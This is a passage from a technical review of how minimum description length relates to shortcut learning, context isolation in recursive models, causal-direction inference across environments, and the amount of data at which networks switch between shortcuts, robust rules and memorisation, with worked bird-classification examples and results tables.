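2. A training photograph and its cut-out show the same bird, so the rule gives the same answer for both. That answer is right for the photograph, so it is also right for the cut-out.
3. The rule therefore labels every training cut-out correctly, using 20 bits.
4. But the shortest rule that can do this takes 300 bits, so the assumption is false.

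The same proof works for any predictor that fits the training data and is shorter than the shortest rule for the relevant part alone. The error occurs on a familiar case. For example, a language model might solve a subproblem correctly inside a long calculation but get it wrong when given it by itself. The theorem guarantees only one such error and does not estimate how common they are.

A predictor can also depend on irrelevant context when the theorem's condition doesn't hold. Yang and colleagues construct a case in which the right rule takes 1 bit for a learner that sees only the relevant part. For a learner that sees everything, a rule with the right behaviour takes 3 bits and a shortcut takes 2, so this learner chooses the shortcut, even though it is longer than the 1-bit rule. The right behaviour can take more bits for a learner that sees everything because its rule must also pick out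 the relevant part.

Adding the cut-outs to the training set would prevent the error described in the proof, because any predictor that fits the training set would then have to label them correctly. The predictor could still mislabel the same birds on a new background.

### Context isolation

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues study context isolation, which means giving the learner only the relevant part of the input. They apply it with a recursive language model, which starts a fresh copy of the same network for each subproblem. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1) modulo 10, one copy doubles 2 and returns 4. Another squares 4 and returns 6, the last digit of 16. The outermost copy then adds 1 to get 7. Each copy passes back only its answer, not its working. A network cannot base its answer to a subproblem on surrounding context that it never receives.

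In principle, hiding this context does not reduce accuracy on the training distribution, because the visible part determines the answer. It also brings little benefit there, because Yang and colleagues proved that a network reading the full record can imitate one that sees only the visible part. The record marks where each subproblem opens and closes, so the network can find the one currently open and apply the same rule to it. This requires a fixed number of extra layers and at most a constant multiple of the original number of parameters. The description of the rule, and therefore the bound on its error rate, grows by no more than a constant factor plus a fixed amount.

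In the experiments, the network that read the full record was even slightly better at predicting individual symbols once it had plenty of training data. The proof shows only that this network can represent the right rule, not that training will find that rule rather than a shortcut.

### Longer calculations and planted shortcuts

Yang and colleagues trained two six-layer transformers on the same arithmetic calculations, one using complete traces (the full written records) and the other using isolated subproblems. One trace of 100 tokens, for example, became 11 subproblem examples. No training trace was longer than 595 tokens. The table gives the accuracy of the final answers on new calculations.

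| Trace length as a multiple of the training limit | Isolated subproblems | Full trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The isolated network's accuracy also fell on the longest calculations, some of which contained subproblems longer than any in training. Excluding the calculations with these longer subproblems raised its accuracy in the last row from 76.4% to 85.0%, so unfamiliar subproblem length explains part of the decline.

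These results don't prove that the full-trace network had learned a shortcut. It used a separate learned vector for each position in the text, and the vectors for positions beyond the longest training example were untrained, which could have caused many of the errors on long traces. A second test grouped calculations by how deeply the subproblems were nested. The full-trace network again got worse as depth increased, while the isolated one stayed accurate. But deeper calculations also tend to be longer, so this test doesn't fully rule out the untrained vectors as the cause.

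Yang and colleagues therefore planted shortcuts whose use they could detect. In one, a long calculation produces a digit z, and the expression raises z to the fourth power and adds another digit, Y. During training, they chose Y so that the final answer always equalled z. For example, if z is 3, its fourth power ends in 1, Y is 2, and the answer is 3. The full-trace network can get this right by copying z from earlier in the trace. The isolated network receives only the 1 and the 2 at the last step. The 1 alone does not determine z, because 1, 3, 7 and 9 all have fourth powers ending in 1.

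At test time, the researchers drew Y at random. If Y is now 5, the right answer is 6, but copying still gives 3. The full-trace network's accuracy fell from 100% to 7.0%, and it returned the copied digit in 92.7% of cases. The isolated network was right 87.3% of the time.

Each of these six tests had 300 expressions in which the shortcut no longer matched the right answer. When the shortcut did match the right answer, the full-trace network scored at least 99.7% in every construction. The sums in the table are modulo 10.

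| What the shortcut uses | Isolated network correct | Full-trace network correct | Full-trace network followed shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A digit from deep in the calculation | 87.3% | 7.0% | 92.7% |
| A number hidden in a helper calculation | 86.0% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
| The sum of the first three intermediate results | 95.7% | 10.3% | 88.0% |
| The sum of the last three intermediate results | 99.7% | 1.0% | 79.7% |
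| The sum of the positions where an intermediate result was zero | 97.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% |
| Whether the answer was at an even or odd position | 99.7% | 9.7% | 90.3% |

In the last row, the task was to tell whether a number was even. During training, the position of the answer matched the correct label, and the researchers reversed this relationship for the test. The network's accuracy was 9.7%, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, which means it was following the position.

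This is stronger evidence for shortcut learning than the results on longer calculations. But Yang and colleagues did not measure the description length of the rules the networks learned. In the fifth construction, the correct final step is to add two digits. In 69.7% of cases, the network followed the shortcut of adding up the positions of zeros, which isn't obviously shorter to describe. The experiments therefore show that the network learned rules tied to irrelevant context, but not that it learned them because they were shorter.

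### Limits of the argument

All of these tasks are artificial, and the researchers chose constructions in which the full trace contained a shortcut that the isolated subproblems did not. They excluded two other kinds because the isolated network could fail there too. In one, the visible part didn't determine which of two earlier results to return. In the other, the visible part contained enough information to recover the hidden digit, so the isolated network could learn the same shortcut. The six results show what can happen when a shortcut is available only in the surrounding context, but the claim that the shortest description is "often" a shortcut would also require evidence of how often this happens in ordinary data.

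Context isolation also requires someone to know which context is relevant. In the arithmetic task, marks in the training traces show where each subproblem begins and ends. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) partly answer this objection in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* by proving that every computable problem has a recursive decomposition. The network then needs exponentially less context at each step than it would for a single full record.

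That proof doesn't show a practical way to decompose a new task. The same paper tested recursive models on logic puzzles and four-by-four Go, but in both cases the networks trained on traces from search procedures that already divided the problem into parts. The paper also notes that each subproblem must still contain the information needed to solve it. Recursion alone doesn't help when the difficulty is finding a relevant sentence in a long document. Likewise, it can remove the background from a bird photograph only if something has already identified the bird.

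The formal guarantee for context isolation is also narrow. It says that the isolated predictor will be correct in any new surroundings, but only on subproblems it solved correctly in training. This is less of a restriction for basic arithmetic, where there are only 100 ordered pairs of digits to add. For photographs, the guarantee excludes nearly every new case, because two pictures of birds are hardly ever identical, even with the background removed. For a new bird, the ordinary bound on the error rate applies only if the new cut-outs come from the same distribution as the training ones.

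Trained networks can do better than this guarantee. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, trained a small transformer to carry out programs one step at a time and to delete its working for each part of the calculation once that part was finished. The training programs were random and had traces of at most 128 lines. The network then ran programs written by people, which had almost no overlap with the training programs, and got every token right. One of these programs, for binary multiplication, had a trace of 7,552 lines.

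The language has only a small, fixed set of operations, and the researchers designed the training data to cover them. Their method is also a weaker form of isolation, because the unfinished outer parts of the calculation remain visible. Deleting finished work hides possible shortcuts but also keeps the text within the network's 4,096-token limit, so we can't tell from the result how much of the success came from hiding shortcuts.

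## The view that causal models become shortest when conditions vary

Context isolation works only if someone already knows which part of the input is irrelevant. On the third view, a learner can find out which part is irrelevant by compressing data from varied conditions.

Two claims support this view. Within a single distribution, describing the cause first and then how the effect depends on it should take fewer bits than starting with the effect. Across many environments, a learner should have to describe a stable mechanism only once, but should need extra bits each time a correlation stops holding.

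### Describing the cause before the effect

*Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (Marx and Vreeken, 2021) uses the altitude and temperature of cities as an example. Lifting a city into the air would cool it, but turning on the heating in every house wouldn't change its altitude, so altitude is the cause. One can describe the joint distribution of altitude (X) and temperature (Y) in either order. The causal order gives the distribution of altitudes, P(X), and then the distribution of temperatures at each altitude, P(Y|X). The reverse order gives P(Y) and then P(X|Y).

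Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, postulate that causal mechanisms carry no information about one another. Knowing where people have built cities, for example, doesn't help anyone describe how air cools with height. The shortest description of the whole distribution then consists of the shortest descriptions of its mechanisms, placed end to end. When X causes Y,

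K(P(X,Y)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X)),

where K is Kolmogorov complexity. (This equation and the next one ignore a constant that doesn't depend on the data or the distribution.)

The reverse order cannot be shorter, because P(Y) and P(X|Y) also determine the joint distribution, and the left-hand side is already the length of the joint distribution's shortest description. It is often longer, because its two parts repeat some information.

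Janzing and Schölkopf give a clear example of this repetition. X is a switch with two equally likely positions, and Y is a measurement that follows a bell curve of width σ, centred at μ − λ or μ + λ depending on the switch. In the causal order, the switch takes almost no bits to describe, and the mechanism takes three numbers: μ, λ and σ. In the reverse order, the distribution of Y is a curve with two humps, which takes the same three numbers to describe. The probability of each switch position given Y is then an S-shaped curve with its midpoint at μ and a steepness that depends on λ/σ². Describing this curve separately repeats information already in the description of Y's distribution.

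Choosing the midpoint and steepness of the S-shaped curve independently of the two humps would generally not produce a pair of bell curves. The reverse mechanism produces the observed data only if those settings exactly match its input. Janzing and Schölkopf treat that match as a reason to reject the reverse direction, even before comparing it with the causal one.

A description in the reverse order is at most twice as long as one in the causal order, because P(Y) and P(X|Y) can each be computed from the joint distribution and so neither takes more bits than the joint distribution does. Janzing and Schölkopf construct distributions that reach this limit, with n bits in the causal direction and 2n in the reverse.

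### Why the independence of mechanisms is a postulate

The general theory of description length doesn't favour either order. For any two strings x and y,

K(x) + K(y|x\*) = K(y) + K(x|y\*),

where x\* is the shortest program that produces x. Both sides equal the length of the shortest joint description of x and y. This symmetry of information means that an ideal compressor gets the same total whether it starts with the list of altitudes or the list of temperatures. The difference between the two orders appears only when one describes the distributions themselves and requires a separate description for each part.

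Under Janzing and Schölkopf's algorithmic Markov condition, the shortest joint description of several objects is as long as the shortest descriptions of each object given its direct causes, added together. The objects can be single texts or genomes, so the condition doesn't require repeated samples. If two texts share a lot of information, one author probably copied the other or both copied a third. A long match alone isn't enough to infer copying. Two people who write down the same 1,000 binary digits may never have communicated if the digits are those of π, because a short program generates the whole string.

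For two connected objects, the condition holds in both directions because of the symmetry of information. The condition can therefore show that the objects are causally connected, but not which one is the cause. Janzing and Schölkopf need their further postulate about mechanisms to find the direction.

They can prove the Markov condition from a model in which a short program computes each object from its causes and an independent input, but they assume the independence of mechanisms as a first principle. They reason that if two mechanisms shared a complicated feature, something would have to explain it, such as one engineer having designed both. They acknowledge that this reasoning would be circular as a proof, because it already assumes the link between shared information and causation.

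Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025), in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*, express the same assumption by drawing each mechanism in the causal graph as an object with no causes of its own. They use this assumption to trace faults. It implies that an observation's degree of anomaly, measured in bits, is the sum of one term for each mechanism, so an investigator can identify the faulty mechanism.

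### From Kolmogorov complexity to MDL

The postulate compares description lengths of the true distributions, but the distributions are unknown and the lengths can't be computed. So in practice, researchers fit models to a sample and compare two-part codes. For the direction from X to Y, they add up the lengths of the model of X, the X data given that model, the model of Y given X, and the Y data given X and that model. They do the same for the other direction and choose the direction with the smaller total. Janzing and Schölkopf suggested this comparison in 2008 but said it wasn't clear that it followed from their Markov condition.

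Marx and Vreeken related the two-part code to the postulate by writing the code in terms of Kolmogorov complexity and averaging it over data drawn from the true distribution. On average, encoding the data takes H(X,Y) bits per pair, where H is the entropy. This amount is the same in both directions, so it cancels, leaving only the model lengths K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X)) and K(P(Y)) + K(P(X|Y)) to compare, as in the original postulate.

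Their theorem covers distributions with finitely many possible values and rational probabilities. It holds on average and doesn't guarantee the right answer for a particular sample. Replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a practical code also requires a class of models that includes the true mechanisms and enough data to estimate them. Even then, if the relation is linear and both the cause and the noise are normally distributed, the reverse description is just as simple as the causal one.

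Marx and Vreeken also warn against using the X data to encode the model of Y given X. In the wrong direction, the data and the model share information, so this encoding would remove the repetition that makes the description longer.

Results with practical codes are mixed. In *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*, Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026) tested methods on the Tübingen benchmark, a collection of real cause-and-effect pairs. Their MDL method scored highest, with 82.0% on a ranking measure where guessing gives 50%. An earlier MDL method called SLOPE scored 80.5%. But on one synthetic collection the two methods scored 0.9% and 1.1%, which means they almost always preferred the wrong direction. Two other methods scored 100% on the same data.

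They also found that earlier methods hardly use the description length of the cause. When they ranked the pairs only by the difference between the description lengths of X and Y, four of these methods scored between 49.0% and 55.6%. Most of the methods' success therefore comes from how compactly one variable predicts the other. These results suggest that description length contains some information about causal direction, but the inferred direction depends heavily on the code used.

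Even a perfect test of causal direction wouldn't show that a classifier should prefer the causal rule. In the bird example, only the labels need coding, so the total doesn't include the length of a description of the birds and backgrounds. The shape rule is 280 bits longer than the background rule and can make up that difference only by leaving fewer exceptions to encode.

### Paying for exceptions in each environment

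Suppose new photographs arrive in environments of 100 birds each, and in every environment the background rule is right only half the time, while the shape rule is still always right. An exception list for the background rule then takes 100 × H(0.5) = 100 bits per environment, so it exceeds the 280 extra bits for the shape rule in the third environment. In the original conditions, where the background rule was right 95% of the time, the list would take almost 1,000 birds to reach that length.

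This assumes that Alice switches to an exception code suited to the new error rate. A fixed predictor that remains 95% confident in the background does worse. It needs an average of 2.20 bits per bird, compared with 0.29 in the original conditions, because wrong answers, which take more bits to encode, are now ten times as common. The table gives total lengths in bits.

| New environments | Lookup table | Background rule with exception list | Background rule, still 95% confident | Shape rule |
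|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 240 | 300 |
| 2 | 200 | 220 | 460 | 300 |
| 3 | 300 | 320 | 679 | 300 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,020 | 2,218 | 300 |

The background rule with its exception list is always 20 bits longer than the lookup table here, because the background no longer predicts anything. The shape rule is the same length as the lookup table at three environments and shorter with more than three.

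A learner that already has data from the original conditions would switch to the shape rule sooner. After the 500 birds in the first version of this example, the shape rule was only 137 bits longer than the background rule with its exceptions, so the shape rule becomes the shortest description during the second new environment.

### The exception tax

In *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, Dittrich and Kinne (2025) call this recurring overhead an exception tax. They propose that it helps explain why brains and deep networks develop similar representations. They consider a learner that ignores changes in the environment and one that corrects for them.

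The example for a learner that ignores changes has two features. One always equals the label. The other equals the label in one context and its opposite in the other, and the learner isn't told which context it is in. If both contexts keep recurring, a rule that uses only the unreliable feature loses at least some fixed number of bits on a constant share of cases, so its total loss grows in proportion to the number of cases. If the two contexts are equally common, the best such rule gives each label a probability of one half and loses 1 bit per case. A rule that uses the reliable feature loses bits only in learning it, and under standard assumptions this loss grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of cases.

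A learner that corrects for changes needs a base model of L₀ bits and a correction for each environment. Dittrich and Kinne count only the part of each correction that the learner cannot work out from earlier ones. If every correction adds at least c bits, then after E environments the description takes at least L₀ + E × c bits. A model that uses only stable structure takes L_inv bits in total and needs no corrections. It becomes shorter once E is greater than

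E\* = (L_inv − L₀) / c.

In the bird example, E\* is (300 − 20)/100 = 2.8, which again means the third environment.

The derivation is simple and depends mostly on the assumption that corrections can't be compressed together. Suppose that each new environment either keeps the usual backgrounds or reverses them completely, and that Alice and Bob know which environment each bird comes from. They then need only one bit per environment to encode whether to swap the background rule's answers. The shape rule would need 280 environments to match the background rule's total description length. A complete reversal is disastrous for a classifier that gets no corrections, but correcting for it takes far fewer bits than correcting for a background that has become useless.

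Dittrich and Kinne acknowledge that corrections with a common pattern can delay the threshold for a long time. Their account is a theoretical proposal with sketched proofs and suggested experiments. They list as open problems a general theorem that separates shortcuts from stable rules and a way to calculate the threshold from the properties of the environments.

### Shifts that change only a few mechanisms

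*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) proposes the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which is that distribution shifts usually come from changes in only a few causal mechanisms. The paper presents this as a consequence of the independence of mechanisms, since a change in one need not alter the rest. A learner with a causal model could then adapt to new conditions by updating the few mechanisms that changed and reusing the others, which would be impossible if every mechanism changed at once.

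In *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) use this to find causal direction. They assume that at least one mechanism, but not all, changes between environments. For two variables, they prove that if either causal mechanism changes, both parts of the reverse description change, provided the changes don't cancel exactly.

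Suppose a second group of cities has the same climate but lies higher in the mountains. The distribution of altitudes is different, but the effect of altitude on temperature is the same, so the causal description needs one update. The reverse description needs two, because temperatures are lower overall and a city with a given temperature is now more likely to be at a high altitude. Measuring the original cities in winter would also require one update in the causal order and two in the reverse order. But if the cities and the season both change, each order needs two updates, so the number of updates doesn't show which order is causal.

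For larger causal graphs, Perry and colleagues count how many of a graph's conditional distributions change between each pair of environments. The true graph never has a higher count than its rivals, and with enough environments its count is likely to be lower than all of theirs. For two variables, let ρ be the probability that a given mechanism differs between two environments. With an even number n of environments, the count identifies the right causal direction with probability at least 1 − 2(1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^(n/2). With 30 environments, this lower bound is 97% when ρ is 0.5 but only 51% when ρ is 0.1 or 0.9, because changes provide little information when they are too rare or affect nearly everything.

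Comparing environments in pairs also matters because, when many environments are pooled, every mechanism will have changed somewhere, even if each pair differs in only a few. In simulations with six variables and perfect tests for change, the pairwise count recovered the whole causal graph once there were enough environments, while a method that pooled the data revealed no more than a single environment could have. Perry and colleagues also applied their count to measurements of 11 proteins under nine experimental conditions. The causal directions mostly matched the accepted network, and the mismatches were in places where the literature is unclear.

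This count gives every changed mechanism equal weight, however many bits the change takes to describe. It therefore supports the idea that a causal model needs fewer updates, but it doesn't show that the total description is shorter. Perry and colleagues also stress that sparse change is a hypothesis and hard to verify.

### How many environments are enough

*Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, May 2026) proves that three environments, a base and two auxiliary ones, can be enough to identify a whole causal graph. The number doesn't grow with the number of variables. Earlier results either needed more environments for larger graphs or made stronger assumptions, such as normally distributed noise.

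They treat each variable as a function of its direct causes and its own noise. The functions must stay the same in every environment, while the noise distributions change. Minimum wages are one of their motivating examples. Card and Krueger's study compared employment in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with employment in Pennsylvania, which had not. The comparison assumes that wages affect employment in the same way in both states.

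The proof uses the slope of the log probability density, which measures how quickly the data become more or less likely as a variable changes. Subtracting this slope in one environment from the slope in another cancels a term that depends only on the fixed functions. For a variable that does not affect the others, the ratio of two such differences depends only on that variable's own noise, so it is independent of all the other variables, which a researcher can test. Removing the variable and repeating the test gives the causal order, from the last effect back to the first cause.

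The assumptions are demanding. The causal graph must have no loops, and all common causes must be among the measured variables. The noise must be recoverable from the data, and independence between variables must reflect the graph rather than effects that happen to cancel. The environments must also differ enough, which requires every noise distribution to change. Every mechanism then shifts in Perry and colleagues' sense, so their pairwise count would not help. The functions stay the same. The two results therefore rely on different kinds of stability, and shifts need not be confined to a few mechanisms to reveal a causal graph.

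Montagna and Locatello tested the algorithm on synthetic data from three environments, with 3,000 observations in each. The order it estimated would rule out about 10% of the causal links in graphs with three variables and 30% in graphs with 20. Four existing methods that don't use multiple environments did no better than a random order. Montagna and Locatello offer the algorithm mainly as a check on the theorem, and they didn't test it on real data.

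Their theorem concerns what one could infer from exact knowledge of each distribution, not description length. A learner could have enough information to identify the causal rule even though a shortcut with exceptions still has a shorter description. The theorem's three environments are unrelated to the third environment in the bird example, which depends on the invented figures of 280 bits and 100 birds.

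### What the argument needs

Causal rules become the shortest description only if the mechanisms are modular, shifts leave most of them unchanged, the shortcut fails in some environments, and the data include the relevant variables.

Mechanisms are modular when one can change without changing the others. Suppose an engineer adjusts the boilers in every town to suit the local climate. Outdoor temperature causes the boilers to produce more or less heat, but their settings now contain information about the climate, so a colder town has both different temperatures and different settings. A learner with the right causal direction would still have to describe the boilers' response again for each town.

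Shifts can also affect too many mechanisms, even when those mechanisms are separate. Suppose each new group of bird photographs has its own convention for labelling doubtful species, which contradicts the shape rule for 11% of birds. The shape rule then needs an exception list of about 50 bits per environment. This reduces its saving over the background rule to 50 bits per environment, so it makes up for its extra length in the sixth environment instead of the third. If the conventions contradicted the shape rule for half the birds, it would save nothing, however many environments there were.

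Having many environments doesn't help if the shortcut works in all of them. If the background always predicts the label, there are no exceptions to encode and the background rule remains 280 bits shorter. The surgical ink in D'Amour and colleagues' skin-cancer example could persist for this reason. If doctors at every clinic mark suspicious lesions before photographing them, data from more clinics will not make the ink less useful for prediction. Dittrich and Kinne warn similarly about camera artefacts, labelling habits and hidden common causes. Any of these can produce a stable correlation that isn't causal, and compression will keep it until the correlation fails in some environment.

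Missing variables can make both causal directions wrong. In a case that Janzing and Schölkopf analyse, every observation of X and Y is a noisy copy of the same hidden string of n random digits. Describing the distribution of either variable takes about n bits, because it amounts to describing the string. A model in which one variable causes the other has to describe the string twice, for a total of 2n bits in either direction. Adding the hidden string to the model reduces this to n bits. A learner that compares only the two directions finds a tie and cannot discover that both are wrong.

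The bird example has a simpler version of this problem. If the photographs are too blurred to show bills, feet or feathers, no rule can use those features, and adding environments will only lengthen the list of exceptions.

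## How the amount of data decides which description is shortest

Cases from new environments quickly lengthen a shortcut's list of exceptions, but extra cases from the original conditions lengthen it too. The three views first differ on this point. Whether the true rule or a shortcut has the shorter description depends on the number of training cases, so a claim that either is shorter means little without that number.

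### Break-even points for the birds

In the bird example, suppose one candidate takes L₁ bits to state plus c₁ per bird, and another takes more to state, L₂, but less per bird, c₂. Their totals are equal when L₁ + c₁N = L₂ + c₂N, which gives the break-even point

N = (L₂ − L₁) / (c₁ − c₂).

This is the extra price of the longer rule divided by what it saves on each bird.

The lookup table takes 1 bit per bird, and the background rule with its exception list takes 20 bits plus 0.2864 per bird. They are equally long at 20/(1 − 0.2864), or about 28 birds. The shape rule takes 300 bits and nothing per bird, so it matches the background rule at 280/0.2864, or about 978 birds. An MDL learner would therefore choose the lookup table up to 28 birds, the background rule from there to 978, and the shape rule after that. It would switch to the shape rule without any photographs from new conditions, because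 listing the 49 or so exceptions among 978 birds takes about as many bits as the 280 that the shape rule adds.

By chance, the number of exceptions among 978 birds typically varies by about seven either way, which moves the break-even point by roughly 100 birds.

If the background is right 99% of the time, the exception list takes only 0.0808 bits per bird, so the shape rule gives the shorter description only after about 3,470 birds (280/0.0808). Exceptions are a fifth as common as before, but the switch takes only 3.5 times as many birds because each rarer exception takes more bits to encode (8.1 instead of 5.7). At the switch, the list contains about 35 exceptions, which together take about 280 bits.

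If the background always predicts the correct label, the switch never happens, as with the path rule in the graph example. More data of the same kind can rule out a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on some training examples.

### When the shape rule also makes mistakes

Suppose now that the shape rule, which has been perfect so far, is right on only 98% of the training birds, because the people who labelled each camera's photographs had their own habits for labelling doubtful birds. Each camera also stamps a small watermark on its pictures. A model that stores all the watermarks and the habits that go with them could reproduce every training label. Suppose this model takes 2,000 bits to describe.

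The shape rule now needs an exception list, which adds H(0.02) = 0.1414 bits per bird. It therefore saves only 0.2864 − 0.1414 = 0.1450 bits per bird compared with the background rule, and becomes shorter at 280/0.1450, or about 1,930 birds. The watermark model takes 1,700 more bits to state than the shape rule but saves 0.1414 bits per bird, so it becomes shorter than the shape rule at 1,700/0.1414, or about 12,020 birds. The shape rule is the shortest description only between those two numbers. The table gives total lengths in bits, including exceptions.

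| Birds | Lookup table | Background rule | Shape rule | Watermark model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 23 | 301 | 2,000 |
| 500 | 500 | 163 | 371 | 2,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,452 | 1,007 | 2,000 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 5,748 | 3,129 | 2,000 |

Increasing the training set from 500 birds to 5,000 helps because the model drops the background rule, but a further increase to 20,000 does harm. Accuracy on held-out photographs from the same cameras rises from 98% to 100%, so the usual test would show an improvement. However, the model has no reliable way to label pictures from a new camera, because it has never stored that camera's watermark.

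The range in which the shape rule is shortest can also disappear. At 1,930 birds, the background and shape rules both take about 573 bits, so if the watermark model took less than that, the shape rule would never be the shortest of the four. It is also never the shortest if it errs on more than about 4.1% of birds, even though it is still more accurate than the background rule.

### A test with digits, colours and watermarks

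Marty and colleagues set out this trade-off for predictors in general and tested it on trained networks. The expected two-part length of N labels, encoded with a predictor p, is

L(p) + N × E[−log₂ p(y|x)].

L(p) is the fixed number of bits needed to describe the predictor. The other term, which replaces the exception list, is the average number of bits needed to encode a label using the predictor's probabilities, multiplied by the number of examples.

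Marty and colleagues compare a simple shortcut, a robust rule and a complex predictor that also uses clues to the environment and is the most accurate on the training distribution. If each takes more bits to describe than the one before but encodes the labels in fewer, the break-even formula gives the lower and upper limits on the amount of data for which the robust rule has the shortest total description. With less data the shortcut's is shorter, and with more data the complex predictor's is. They conclude that limiting the training data can act as regularisation, which restrains how complex the learned predictor becomes.

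The benchmark is the watermarked digit task mentioned earlier, in which a network must tell whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. The digits are red or green. In one environment red goes with the high digits and green with the low ones, and in the other this is reversed. A watermark is a column of 32 black or white pixels at the right edge of an image.

One scenario, without watermarks, tests the lower limit. Three-quarters of the images come from one environment, so colour predicts the label 75% of the time, while the digit always determines it. An ideal predictor using only colour would need H(0.25) = 0.81 bits per image to encode the labels. A predictor that read the digits perfectly would need no bits for the labels, but the predictor itself would take longer to describe.

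The other scenario tests the upper limit. The environments are equally common, so colour alone doesn't predict the label. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so even a predictor that reads every digit perfectly is right only 85% of the time and needs 0.61 bits per image. Each environment has its own 50 watermarks. A watermark alone doesn't predict the label, but it identifies the environment and therefore what the colour means. Together, watermark and colour determine every label exactly, including the flipped ones. A predictor that uses them has to store all 100 patterns and would fail if they changed.

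### How they estimated the lengths

To measure a feature's description length, Marty and colleagues made a separate data set in which they shuffled everything else among the images, so that a network trained on it could learn only that feature. The extra bits in that network's prequential code gave the fixed part of the description length, calculated in nearly the same way as Yang and colleagues' prequential regret. For the number of bits per example, they used each trained network's average loss on held-out images from the original task.

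They also calculated the description length of half-trained versions of each predictor. A network that has learned only the rough outlines of the digits takes fewer bits to describe than one that can read untidy handwriting, but it needs more bits to encode the labels. For each version, total length plotted against N is a straight line, and the predicted choice at any N is the version whose line is lowest.

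Separately, they trained small networks with two hidden layers on the original task, using different amounts of data. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled that feature across the test images and measured the fall in accuracy. The observed switching point was the amount of data at which shuffling one feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other.

The networks followed the predicted order. In the colour scenario, they relied on colour when data were scarce and on the digit when there were more. In the watermark scenario, they relied most on the digit at intermediate amounts of data, then switched to the watermarks as the amount grew. Marty and colleagues repeated this while varying the reliability of the colours, the share of flipped labels and the number of watermarks. The networks needed less data to switch to the digit when colour was less reliable, as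 in the bird example, and less data to switch to the watermarks when more labels were flipped. More watermarks should delay the switch to watermarks, because there is more to store. Across all configurations, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

The switches were less sharp than predicted. An ideal compressor drops colour completely at the break-even point, but the networks switched gradually and used both features for a while. Marty and colleagues suggest that a hybrid that partly reads the digit and partly uses the colour may compress better near the switch, but their list of candidates contained no hybrids. *Complexity Matters* (2024), which varied the complexity and strength of shortcuts in a similar way, found that networks keep the shortcut even after they have fully learned the intended feature. A network past its switching point can therefore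 still be partly vulnerable when the shortcut stops predicting the label.

### How much the prediction explains

This is the most direct evidence in the literature that description length predicts which feature a network will use, because the predicted numbers of examples could easily have been wrong. However, the description lengths come from training the same kind of network on each feature, so the theory predicts what the network does with several features at once from how quickly it learns each one alone.

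The correlation could also be high even if the estimated description lengths were far from correct. The break-even point is proportional to the difference between two of these lengths, so if every estimate were three times too high, every predicted switch would come three times too late and the correlation would be unchanged. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) found that prequential estimates of how much structure a model learns were typically several times larger than those from a stricter, slower method, although the two rose and fell together. In Marty and colleagues' results, however, the predicted and observed points were also close to equal, so the prequential estimates seem to be about the right size for these networks.

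The experiment covers one image benchmark, small networks and features that the researchers could separate cleanly. Real photographs contain many overlapping, partly reliable features, and there may be no single dominant feature for a network to switch from. Researchers also have to identify a feature before they can calculate its description length. Marty and colleagues knew about the watermarks because they had added them. A hospital that doesn't know its scanner leaves a mark on each image can't calculate how much data it would take for a network to start using that mark.

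### Switching points in other experiments

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, studied the switch between memorising and following a rule. They trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, using weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They then measured the overall size of the weights a network needs to give its answers with a certain confidence. This size rose with the number of training examples in networks that could only memorise, because the labels were random, but stayed flat in networks that had learned the rule. There should then be a critical amount of data at which memorising and following the rule need weights of the same size, like the 28 birds at which the lookup table stops being the shortest description.

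The theory predicts that a network can stop generalising if it is trained further on too little of its original data. Varma and colleagues confirmed this with networks that had already learned to add perfectly. When they continued training on a subset smaller than the critical size, with no new examples, accuracy on other sums fell from 100% to nearly zero. The drop was sharp and occurred at the same subset size regardless of the strength of the weight decay. Close to the critical size, at least 6 of 200 new networks generalised only partly, which resembles the gradual switches in the digit experiment.

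*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change in transformers trained on a fixed set of tasks. In one experiment, each task was an urn with its own mix of coloured balls, and the network had to predict the next ball from those already drawn. It could use a general rule that estimates the mix from the draws, or it could memorise the training urns and identify which one the balls came from. Memorising predicts better on the training urns, but it takes more bits to describe and fails on new urns. With a moderate number of urns, the networks started with the general rule and switched to memorising as training continued.

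Their formula for the changeover is close to the break-even formula. The amount of training at which the two strategies are equally likely is

N = (ΔK^β / (γΔL))^(1/(1−α)),

where ΔL is how much better memorising predicts, and ΔK^β is the difference in complexity, with each strategy's compressed size raised to the power β. Setting α to 0 and β and γ to 1 leaves price divided by saving. With those three numbers fitted to the networks' behaviour, the formula matched their predictions closely in three kinds of task (an R² of 0.97 in linear regression, for example). More urns make memorising both longer to describe and less of an improvement on the general rule, so the changeover comes disproportionately later. The fitted numbers make this a weaker test than one with prices measured beforehand, but it extends the upper limit to a setting without images or watermarks.

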